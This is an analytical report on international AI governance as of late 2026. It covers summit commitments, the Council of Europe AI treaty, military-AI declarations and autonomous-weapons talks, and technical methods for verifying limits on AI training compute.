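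Each company had promised its own safety framework, so watchdogs could list the companies that missed the same deadline. If each government had promised to publish its own proposal for a threshold, journalists could have listed the governments that had failed to do so in February 2025.

The refusals to sign in Paris drew much more attention than the missing thresholds, because the list of signatories was public and no government had to announce that it had stopped working on the Seoul plan. Two names were absent from the list. The ministers could have renegotiated openly by extending the deadline in the Paris statement, or by saying that the science was not ready. Their acknowledgment at Seoul that the science of AI safety needed more data would have given the second explanation some support.

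Other summit promises have fared better. The UN dialogue on AI governance, which the Paris signatories had promised to start, took place in July 2026 with ministers and leaders from some 160 countries, according to the South Korean news site OhmyNews (2026). It produced no agreement, but the signatories had promised only discussion. A permanent organisation, the UN, convened the dialogue, so it did not depend on the interests of the next summit's host.

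### What the Council of Europe treaty requires

The Framework Convention on AI is more demanding in form than the summit declarations. Its parties must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting on their behalf, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty sets out principles such as transparency, accountability and privacy, and requires remedies for people whose rights an AI system violates.

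Article 3 lets each party choose between applying the treaty's principles directly to other private companies and taking "other appropriate measures" against the risks. The Dutch government's Treaty Database records that the EU, like Norway, chose to apply the principles, and that the EU declared it would do so through the AI Act. Article 3 also lets a party change its declaration at any time, so a government could move from the stricter option to the looser one without anyone's approval and still comply with the treaty.

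A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also largely excludes research on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy.

These exclusions cover some of the most powerful uses of AI by governments, such as intelligence work. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, considers the treaty's flexible, principle-based design a strength but expects the exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity to limit its effect. "Exemption" slightly overstates the rule on companies, since every party must do something about them, but "appropriate measures" is vague enough that a government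 could defend almost any existing policy.

The convention relies on reports to check compliance. Within two years of becoming a party, and periodically after that, each party must report to a Conference of the Parties on what it has done to carry out the treaty. The conference decides the format of the reports. It is not a court and cannot impose sanctions, as Portfolio points out, though over time its interpretations could create shared expectations of what the treaty requires. The reports would at least give outsiders something to compare with each government's conduct. None is due yet, because the two-year period cannot begin until the treaty is in force. Each party must also have its own national mechanism to oversee compliance, with enough independence and resources to do so.

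### Who has signed and who has ratified

The Council of Europe treaty on AI gained ten signatories on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, and eleven more over the next 21 months. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris summit. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). China has not signed.

The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed, according to LexBlog. In late October 2026, only the EU had ratified it. Even if four states had done so before the end of that month, the treaty could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027, so it is not in force in December 2026.

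The EU's ratification counts towards the five the treaty needs to take effect, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately. The Council of Europe says in a leaflet that the signatories include every member of the G7, but this is true only if the EU's signature covers France, Germany and Italy. If EU countries continue to leave the treaty to the EU, the three ratifications must come from the Council's other 19 members, of which 15 have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

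Three ratifications from a group of 15 should be attainable, and several of these states are small countries with few AI developers to object. But they may have little reason to hurry. Portfolio notes that the EU could move first because it already had a detailed law through which to apply the treaty. A state without such a law has to decide what to regulate before it can say how it will comply. Portfolio adds that governments now treat AI as an issue of industrial policy and national security, and may hesitate to accept shared rules if their competitors do not. The EU had already accepted the burden of regulation when it passed the AI Act, so ratifying the treaty added little to it.

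### What the American signature now means

The Biden administration signed the convention four months before it left office. The Trump administration has not ratified it, and the Dutch register does not show that the United States has renounced its signature. The United States is therefore still a signatory and, like Britain, is only obliged not to undermine the treaty.

Even that duty binds the United States less directly, because it signed the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law. The duty is also light. Refusing to regulate AI companies would hardly breach it, because the AI treaty lets even full parties choose their own measures for companies.

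The United States is unlikely to ratify the treaty under its current government. Ratification would normally require the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Washington opposes international regulation of AI because it believes this would hold back innovation. The United States could also give formal notice that it does not intend to join, as it did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. That would end its remaining duty as a signatory, but the signature places almost no burden on the administration, so it has little reason to attract criticism by withdrawing it. If the signature stands, a later president could seek ratification without signing again.

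The United States' signature mainly shows what its government thought in 2024, and is not enough on its own to count the country as a supporter of binding AI rules today.

### Which form holds governments to more

Delay in ratifying the treaty is easy to see because the register lists the dates on which each state signed and ratified. Britain and the United States signed 27 months ago and have not ratified. No equivalent record exists for the Seoul thresholds, so a reader has to compare three declarations, each with different signatories, to notice that the task of setting them no longer appears.

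States have so far faced few consequences for delaying ratification, even though the delay is public. Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose work Portfolio summarises, calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of binding law but, for now, governments mainly use it to signal their support. A public register of ratifications can put pressure on a state only if voters or other governments care that it has not ratified, and few seem to.

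States also have a stronger reason to weaken a treaty before signing than a loose declaration, because the treaty may bind them. Vladislava Stoyanova, a law scholar at Lund University, stresses that negotiation within the Council of Europe shaped how the convention covers public authorities and private companies. The convention lets each state choose how to cover companies and exempts national security. These concessions made it easier for states with very different laws to sign, but none of those states has ratified it yet. The EU is the only party that has, and it chose the stricter option on companies and would probably have accepted a stronger treaty.

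Negotiators gave up part of the treaty's content in 2024 in exchange for support that may never become binding. The concessions were not necessarily a mistake, because a stricter text might have lost the United States, Britain or Japan at the start, and nobody could have known in 2024 how American policy would change. If four more states ratify, the reporting system will begin, and the conference could press parties to explain what their "appropriate measures" are.

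Even full ratification would not revive the Seoul plan, because the convention sets no thresholds for severe risks and mostly excludes research before release. A newer initiative, led by Finland and Norway, comes closer. It proposes an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries have signed it with the EU's backing, Uuk reported in October 2026. If its founders gave it the task, such a body could develop the thresholds between summits, whatever theme the next host chose.

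## Military AI: declarations, refusals and the consensus rule

The Council of Europe's treaty does not cover national defence, so governments have dealt with military AI elsewhere. Since 2023 they have endorsed three non-binding texts at summits on the subject, and the latest has the fewest signatories. They have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under a rule that lets any one of 128 states block a decision. The United States and China, which both declined to sign the latest summit text, have also made promises directly to each other.

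### Three summits and their signatories

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). In The Hague in February 2023, 57 states agreed on a Call to Action. They included every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia (GCSP, *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, 2023). In Seoul in September 2024, 61 states supported a Blueprint for Action (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024*, 2024). The United States endorsed both texts, but China endorsed only the first. India and Israel attended the Seoul summit without signing, and the organisers excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine (Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*, 2024).

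Support fell at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its Pathways to Action, and the United States and China did not, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. More countries signed later. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, counted 40 three weeks after the summit. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45 signatories, including three nuclear-armed states: Britain, France and Pakistan. Support therefore fell by about a quarter after Seoul, although the initial count of 35 suggests a fall of two-fifths.

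### What the three texts contain

The Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) mostly acknowledged the opportunities and risks of military AI and invited states to develop national policies. The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) added principles on human control, including control over nuclear weapons. The 2026 REAIM text contains more practical steps but leaves out nuclear weapons.

| Subject | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
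|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions | Human judgement and control over the use of force | AI supports human judgement and does not replace it |
| Nuclear weapons | Nothing | Human control over actions critical to decisions on their use | Nothing |
| Testing | A warning against adopting AI without enough of it | A commitment to discuss rigorous testing | Testing requirements in military policy and procurement |
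| Legal review of new weapons | Nothing specific | Encouragement to develop procedures | A call to conduct reviews, in line with existing obligations |
| Records | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Audit trails and incident reporting |
| Contact between states | Exchange of good practices | Measures to build confidence and reduce risk | Information on national oversight, possible visits and crisis communication |

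Outsiders could check whether governments follow some of the 2026 recommendations. One encourages each government to name a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer, and a journalist could ask who that is. But many of the recommendations begin with "consider" or "encourage", and states need to share information only "where consistent with national security", so a government could endorse the text and change very little.

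The summit's text also left out three of the five core recommendations from its own expert commission, according to the RSIS commentary by Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu. These were a binding agreement on human control over nuclear use, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts.

### Specific wording or changed politics

Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the A Coruña text, told Reuters that some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. If concreteness alone drove states away, support should also have fallen in Seoul, where officials called the Blueprint more action-oriented than its predecessor, according to Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. Instead, the number of signatories rose slightly. States may have tolerated the Blueprint's principles and balked only at audit trails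 and procurement rules.

For the United States, changed politics is the better explanation. It voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in November 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US objection that the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime". The resolution urged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and provided for a three-day meeting, but it required no audit trails or tests. Since the United States rejected that resolution and had refused to sign the Paris summit statement earlier the same year, it would probably have rejected a vaguer text in A Coruña as well.

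China had already declined to endorse the Seoul summit's text in 2024, before President Trump returned to office, so later changes in American policy cannot explain its refusal. The nuclear clause is not a convincing explanation either, because President Xi agreed to much the same principle with President Biden two months later. China may object mainly to accepting the content in a forum led by others, rather than to the content itself, but this is a guess.

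The remaining absentees are harder to explain. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Harjani and Liu mention fears that the United States might annex Greenland, and think the process lost momentum when the summit was delayed from late 2025 to February 2026. But most of the European allies signed. Few governments had turned against the subject, since 166 states had voted three months before the summit for the UN resolution that the United States opposed. The more specific text is therefore more likely to explain the other absences than the American one. The vote doesn't prove this, because voting for a meeting commits a government to less than endorsing a list of changes to its armed forces, and some states may have followed the United States.

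### How one state can stop a text

The talks in Geneva could lead to binding rules, but they cover only lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a drone whose operator chooses each target is not such a weapon. States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, which has separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Many governments want to add one on autonomous weapons.

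The convention's parties decide by consensus, so one of the 128 can block negotiations on a protocol even if the other 127 want them. It can do this without openly opposing the protocol, by disputing the procedure, requesting edits or asking for more time until the meeting ends.

Russia did much of this at the review conference that opened on 16 November 2026, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. On the first day it objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union, which pushed the discussions into an informal format. That Thursday it repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. The headline appeared before the conference ended, and the conference did reach an agreement early that Saturday.

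A state can also use the consensus rule to weaken a text without blocking it. In September, a group of government experts agreed on a report on autonomous weapons. At the preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Austria accepted the report anyway because the alternative was no report.

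This had a precedent at the previous review conference, in 2021, when opposition from Russia, the United States and others sent the subject back to the experts. Switzerland, speaking also for Germany, regretted that some countries had misused the consensus rule, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* (roughly, "International community fails to outlaw so-called killer robots").

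The best argument for consensus is that it keeps the major military powers in the talks. A treaty that Russia and the United States refused to join would not bind leading developers of these weapons. Even South Africa, which wants a clear mandate to negotiate, warned in September against moving the discussions elsewhere. But the argument holds only if the powers eventually accept something, and Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for any additional restriction.

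### The mandate that ended in 2026

In 2023, the convention's parties had tasked the expert group with formulating, by consensus, a set of elements for an "instrument", without deciding in advance whether that would be a treaty or something weaker. The group's report was due at the 2026 review conference, though the parties preferred that it finish the work before the end of 2025, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

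The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026, missing the preferred date but fulfilling its mandate. The report characterises lethal autonomous weapons, something the United States said the group had long been unable to do. It also affirms that the laws of war apply to these weapons, requires human judgement and control to ensure compliance with those laws, and lists ways to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

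That mandate did not require the parties to negotiate a treaty next. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for one by the end of 2026, but states that ignored his deadline did not break any commitment they had made.

Before the review conference, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, unsuccessfully proposed starting negotiations on binding limits. The new mandate gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The length looks like a compromise, since the Red Cross and campaigners wanted one year of negotiations and the United States had proposed five.

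Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Both views are partly right. The experts now have to write an instrument rather than list its elements, but any party that opposes binding rules can block them again in 2028.

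Nakamitsu said the dispute over procedure had also prevented the conference from reviewing how parties carry out existing rules. The consensus requirement, which is usually blamed for blocking new commitments, here blocked a review of existing ones as well.

### Majority votes and a way round the rule

In the UN General Assembly, a majority can adopt a resolution over the objections of powerful states. In December 2024 the assembly approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (Klare, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). A year later the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

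The requests have also become stronger. The 2025 text called on the convention's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. In October 2026, according to the Red Cross, 163 states in the assembly's disarmament committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. The following month, the Geneva conference could not agree to negotiate one.

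Like summit declarations, these resolutions are not binding. The votes are still useful evidence, because they force governments to take positions they can leave vague in Geneva.

They also show that a government's support for a principle can depend on the forum. The United States endorsed human control over nuclear decisions in the Seoul Blueprint, but in November 2025 it voted against a resolution that, among other things, called on nuclear-armed states to ensure such control. The committee approved the resolution by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, and every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained, according to RSIS. The change of president may explain the American vote, but Britain, a co-host of the Seoul summit, did not support the resolution either.

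Supporters of a treaty may be able to avoid the consensus rule without leaving the convention. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points to Article 8, under which a state can propose a new protocol in writing. The secretary-general then asks all parties for their views, and if a majority (65) agrees, he must convene a negotiating conference open to every state. By August 2026, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text.

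On paper, enough states already favoured negotiations to win a vote. But a state that favours negotiations by consensus might not vote to hold them over Russian and American objections. Several governments also said in September that they feared splitting the talks between forums. Panama, at least, suggested exploring Article 8. A protocol made this way would bind only the states that joined it. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines also began among willing states, and Stern reports that campaigners hoped for similar pressure on the countries that stayed out.

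### What the United States and China promised each other

No third country can block an agreement between two governments. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must remain in human hands. In September 2026, the United States and China added a channel for AI incidents. On 19 November 2026, the fourth day of the Geneva conference, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and discussed human control over military AI.

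Accounts differ on what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's description of the agreement on American television the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and later gave a much narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

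China's account is vaguer than either. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (roughly, "An algorithm must not decide on life and death") points out. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

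The accounts are compatible, but only Bessent's contains a rule that a government could break, and even that rule leaves its main terms open. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither side has defined a major operation or explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If approving the operation is enough, the Shenzhen pledge would let an army launch a thousand drones that choose their own targets, the kind of weapon that most governments in Geneva wanted to restrict.

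Outsiders cannot check any of this from what the two governments have published. Even an inspector who watched a strike would struggle to tell whether an officer had weighed the decision or just accepted a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He also said that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries.

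An incident channel is easier to test in one respect, because either government can send a message and see whether the other answers. But the channel can't reveal an incident that one government hides.

The nuclear pledge is as hard to verify as the Shenzhen one, but it may need less verification. A leader gains little by giving software the power to start a nuclear war, and could lose control of the most important decision a government makes. Because the gain from breaking the pledge (g in the condition for when a party benefits from breaking a commitment) is small, even a low chance of detection might be enough to deter it. In conventional combat, waiting for a human to decide can mean losing a battle, so the temptation to break the promise is much greater.

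### The security dilemma, and why restraint can serve rivals

Officials who resist limits often describe a security dilemma, in which each country arms to protect itself and so gives its rivals a reason to do the same. In A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called it a "prisoner's dilemma" and said governments want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves in comparison with adversaries. Signatories of the Hague text, including China and the United States, expressed the same worry in its eighth paragraph, where they recognised that adopting AI too late "may result in a military disadvantage".

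The dilemma is a better reason to refuse strict limits than to refuse the summit texts. Ukraine endorsed both the 2024 and the 2026 texts while using AI-enabled drones in a war, and evidently did not expect that signing would require it to give them up.

The same paragraph of the Hague text also contains a partial reply, a warning that adopting AI too early, without enough testing, may cause inadvertent harm. Some of that harm falls on both sides. If a faulty system mistakes an exercise for an attack and fires, the country that built it may end up in a war it did not want.

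A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Two rivals each decide whether to wait for human approval before a strike or to automate the decision. Both get 3 if they wait and 2 if they automate. If only one automates, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Automating is then the better choice whatever the rival does, although both would prefer that neither did. Now suppose that each country that automates creates a risk of accidental war, which costs both countries 1.5 on average. The payoffs to one country become:

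| | Rival waits | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 3 | −1.5 |
| **Automate** | 2.5 | −1 |

A country that expects its rival to wait now does better by waiting too, even without a penalty for breaking the agreement, but it does slightly better by automating if it expects its rival to automate. The remaining obstacle is each country's fear that the other will automate. If the expected cost of accidents rose above 2, each country would wait whatever the other did, which may be close to the case for nuclear weapons.

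Bessent made this argument more simply, saying that the Shenzhen agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He also said that American laboratories must keep their lead over China. The two positions are consistent because a government can try to build better AI than its rival and still want both armies to keep a person in charge of starting a war. Brekelmans likewise said that the speed of Russian and Chinese development made it more urgent both to develop military AI and to work on its responsible use.

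How far the reply applies beyond nuclear weapons depends on how dangerous the accidents are. A drone that hits the wrong vehicle in an existing war is a disaster for the people inside, but may do little harm to the army that sent it. In such cases the original dilemma probably still holds, and Russia said in September that it saw big advantages in autonomous weapons. Rivals have more reason to cooperate on systems that could start or widen a war between them. For these systems, the A Coruña text suggests exchanging information and arranging crisis communications, which could give each side some reason to believe that the other is waiting.

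## What could be checked in an agreement on AI development

A promise to keep humans in charge of military AI gives an inspector little to examine. Training a leading AI model is easier to observe, because it takes thousands of specialised chips and megawatts of electricity, often for months. No international agreement limits training yet, but researchers have drafted several and worked out in some detail how governments could check compliance.

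### A limit on training compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

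The limit is strict, since two well-known open models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times the compute it allows. *How to Catch a GPU* lists three looser drafts, one that would ban runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and two that would set the limit at 10²⁷.

An H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run uses 40% of that capacity, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but 10,000 chips would take less than three days. Inspectors who visited a large site once a year could miss a banned run.

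*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, published in July 2025, breaks the problem into four claims that all have to be true:

- Each declared site did the work its operator reported.
- That work complied with the rules.
- The declared sites did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has a large site that they did not declare.

A party could also combine small violations, for example by hiding some chips and under-reporting the work done by others. The report therefore suggests setting a lower threshold for each check than for the whole agreement, such as half as much.

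### Declaring chips and tracking new ones

Chip owners would first declare what chips they have and where they keep them. Inspectors could then count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave the site. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that governments could start doing this immediately if host countries let inspectors in. They favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because a developer can spread one training run over many sites.

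New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored site.

Chips already sold are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. That last million is probably spread among many small owners, but a state that gathered even 1% of it would have a cluster of 10,000 chips.

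### Searching for undeclared sites

Large data centres can be recognised in satellite images, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for the size of the building. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a test in which a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four sites are too few to show that smaller data centres are impossible to find.

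Small data centres are hard to identify from their cooling equipment or size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Small sites are also hard to pick out from electricity records. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power. Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. The paper does not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although it considers the upper end of that range difficult to conceal.

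Whether a small hidden site matters depends on the limit. The table shows how long a secret cluster of H100s running at 40% utilization would take to reach each of three proposed limits.

| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

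A stricter compute limit offers more protection if everyone complies, but it is much harder to verify. If the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors need to find only very large sites, which satellites do well. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could be broken within a month by a site too small for satellites to identify reliably.

### The compute account

For declared sites, inspectors can compare what the chips could have done with what the operator says they did. Suppose that a site has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and runs them at 40% of capacity for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. The total is

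10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The total changes in proportion to each input. With 9,000 chips, it falls to 0.93 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and with 11,000 it rises to 1.14 × 10²⁵. If the chips run at 30% of capacity, the total is 0.78 × 10²⁵, and at 50% it is 1.30 × 10²⁵. A single training run that used all this computation would exceed a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of capacity but not at 38%.

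Under the stricter limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, small errors in counting chips matter even more. If inspectors overlook 1,000 of 11,000 chips, those 1,000 chips can do 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, enough for a banned run.

An operator can also hide work by running its chips more efficiently than inspectors assume. Over 30 days, the 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose the operator declares 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP of permitted work, such as answering users' questions with existing models. If inspectors assume the chips average 40% of their peak speed, this work accounts for all 7.2 million chip-hours. But if the chips averaged 50%, the work took only 5.76 million chip-hours, and the operator could have used the remaining 1.44 million to do another 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in secret.

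Inspectors could close this gap by assuming that every operator achieves 50% use. An honest operator that managed only 40% would be unable to explain a fifth of its chip-hours. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests helping such operators become more efficient, perhaps with compensation. It also suggests that inspectors compare the chips' power use and other physical signals with those expected from the declared work.

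### What power meters can reveal

Inspectors can attach a power meter without relying on the operator's chips or software. But the energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. A cheating operator can therefore run its declared work using less energy and use the energy it saves for undeclared work.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden work power monitoring could miss on Nvidia's older A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide at least 41%. With the most favourable extra checks, including the ability to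 re-run declared work under the same conditions, the unexplained share fell to 5.9%.

If the last figure held for the site with 10,000 chips, it would still amount to 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 30 days, which would be tolerable under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP but not under a limit of 10²⁴.

Power meters are better for detecting training than for measuring total computation. A large training run alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, which makes the site's power use rise and fall. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a method that detected at least 96% of simulated runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, when operators did not try to hide them. Of eight ways to hide training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective, concealing it in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method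 still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model while hiding it this way took 93% to 267% more compute.

These results are encouraging because a cheater would have to give up a lot for a modest chance of avoiding detection. But the power traces were modelled rather than recorded at a working data centre. The method also detects a rhythm in power use rather than training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm can set off a false alarm.

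### Protecting people who report violations

Staff may know about a violation that measuring devices would not detect, but a state hiding a violation could watch its engineers and intercept their messages. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes that many employees regularly visit a nearby office secured by the inspectors. If everyone goes and stays equally long, the visits do not reveal who reported something. Employees could also check their employer's declarations there, since someone may know that a declaration is false without knowing why.

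Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, also proposes financial rewards for whistleblowers and asylum for them and their families. The model for the rewards is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards can't help if only a small, loyal group knows about a prohibited project.

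### How the six layers support each other

The July 2025 report groups its methods into six layers of verification, three of them technical and three dependent on people. Once fully developed, each layer should be able to check all four claims on its own, so inspectors would not have to rely on any single one.

| Layer | Evidence it provides | Main weakness | What can compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
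| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | The inspected party may have designed, made or tampered with the chip | Separate devices that both sides have examined |
| Network taps | Samples of data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware, and encrypted data is useless without the key | Power sensors, which do not read the data |
| Analogue sensors, with re-running of declared work | Power use and other physical signals | They are imprecise | Chip records and network data |
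| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A small or loyal team may stay silent | Technical records that need no informant |
| Interviews | Contradictions between people's accounts | Staff may lie convincingly | Declarations and device records to compare with their answers |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants and other secret sources | Other countries can't easily check it | Inspections that all parties can examine |

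The human layers also make the technical ones harder to defeat. To build a hidden flaw into a chip, a state would need engineers to design it and factory staff to approve it, and any of them could reveal it. Model development also involves many people, with OpenAI listing 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listing 1,254 for its first Gemini models. As AI takes over more of the development work, fewer people will know what a developer is doing.

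The layers help most if they fail for different reasons. Two independent layers that each catch half of all violations would together catch 75%, but if the same trick defeats both, the second adds nothing. Devices attached to known chips provide no evidence about hidden ones. For technical layers to cover hidden chips, chips would need to be tracked from the factory or built so that they cannot run without permission.

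### What is ready and what is not

Some of these methods need only political agreement, while others do not yet work against a determined state.

| Method | State of development | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Possible now | Entry to the site, but not to code |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Possible now, with uncertain results | Only answers to agreed questions |
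| Satellite searches | Reliable now above about 10 megawatts | None |
| Power meters for a whole site | Meters exist; tests of the detection method used simulated data | Power readings only |
| Slow connections between groups of chips, to prevent large training runs | Probably needs minor changes to existing technology | Physical access, but not to code |
| Network taps and re-running of declared work | Pilots in 2026 | Code, data and models, inside a secure environment |
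| Secure processors beside AI chips | Less than two years to design and test one version, by a 2024 estimate | The processor may read the chip's memory |
| Meters inside chips, proof of training and remote off-switches | Still in research and development in April 2026 | Depends on the design |

The last row comes from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which rated 20 mechanisms. It found that the mechanisms treaties most need were still in research and development, while most of the readily available ones provided only monitoring or administrative enforcement.

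Estimates for a complete system are longer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that states could verify rules on AI in data centres "within a few years if serious efforts are made". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative likewise expects that a scalable system for the most sensitive work may take a few years of intense effort. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends, among other next steps, building one fully verifiable data centre.

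Work has begun on smaller systems. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used measurements of the current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running work on a rack of H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing is testing other mechanisms on H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes its results, including failures. Amodo builds such hardware and so has a reason to be optimistic, but a team free to publish failures is a good safeguard against that bias.

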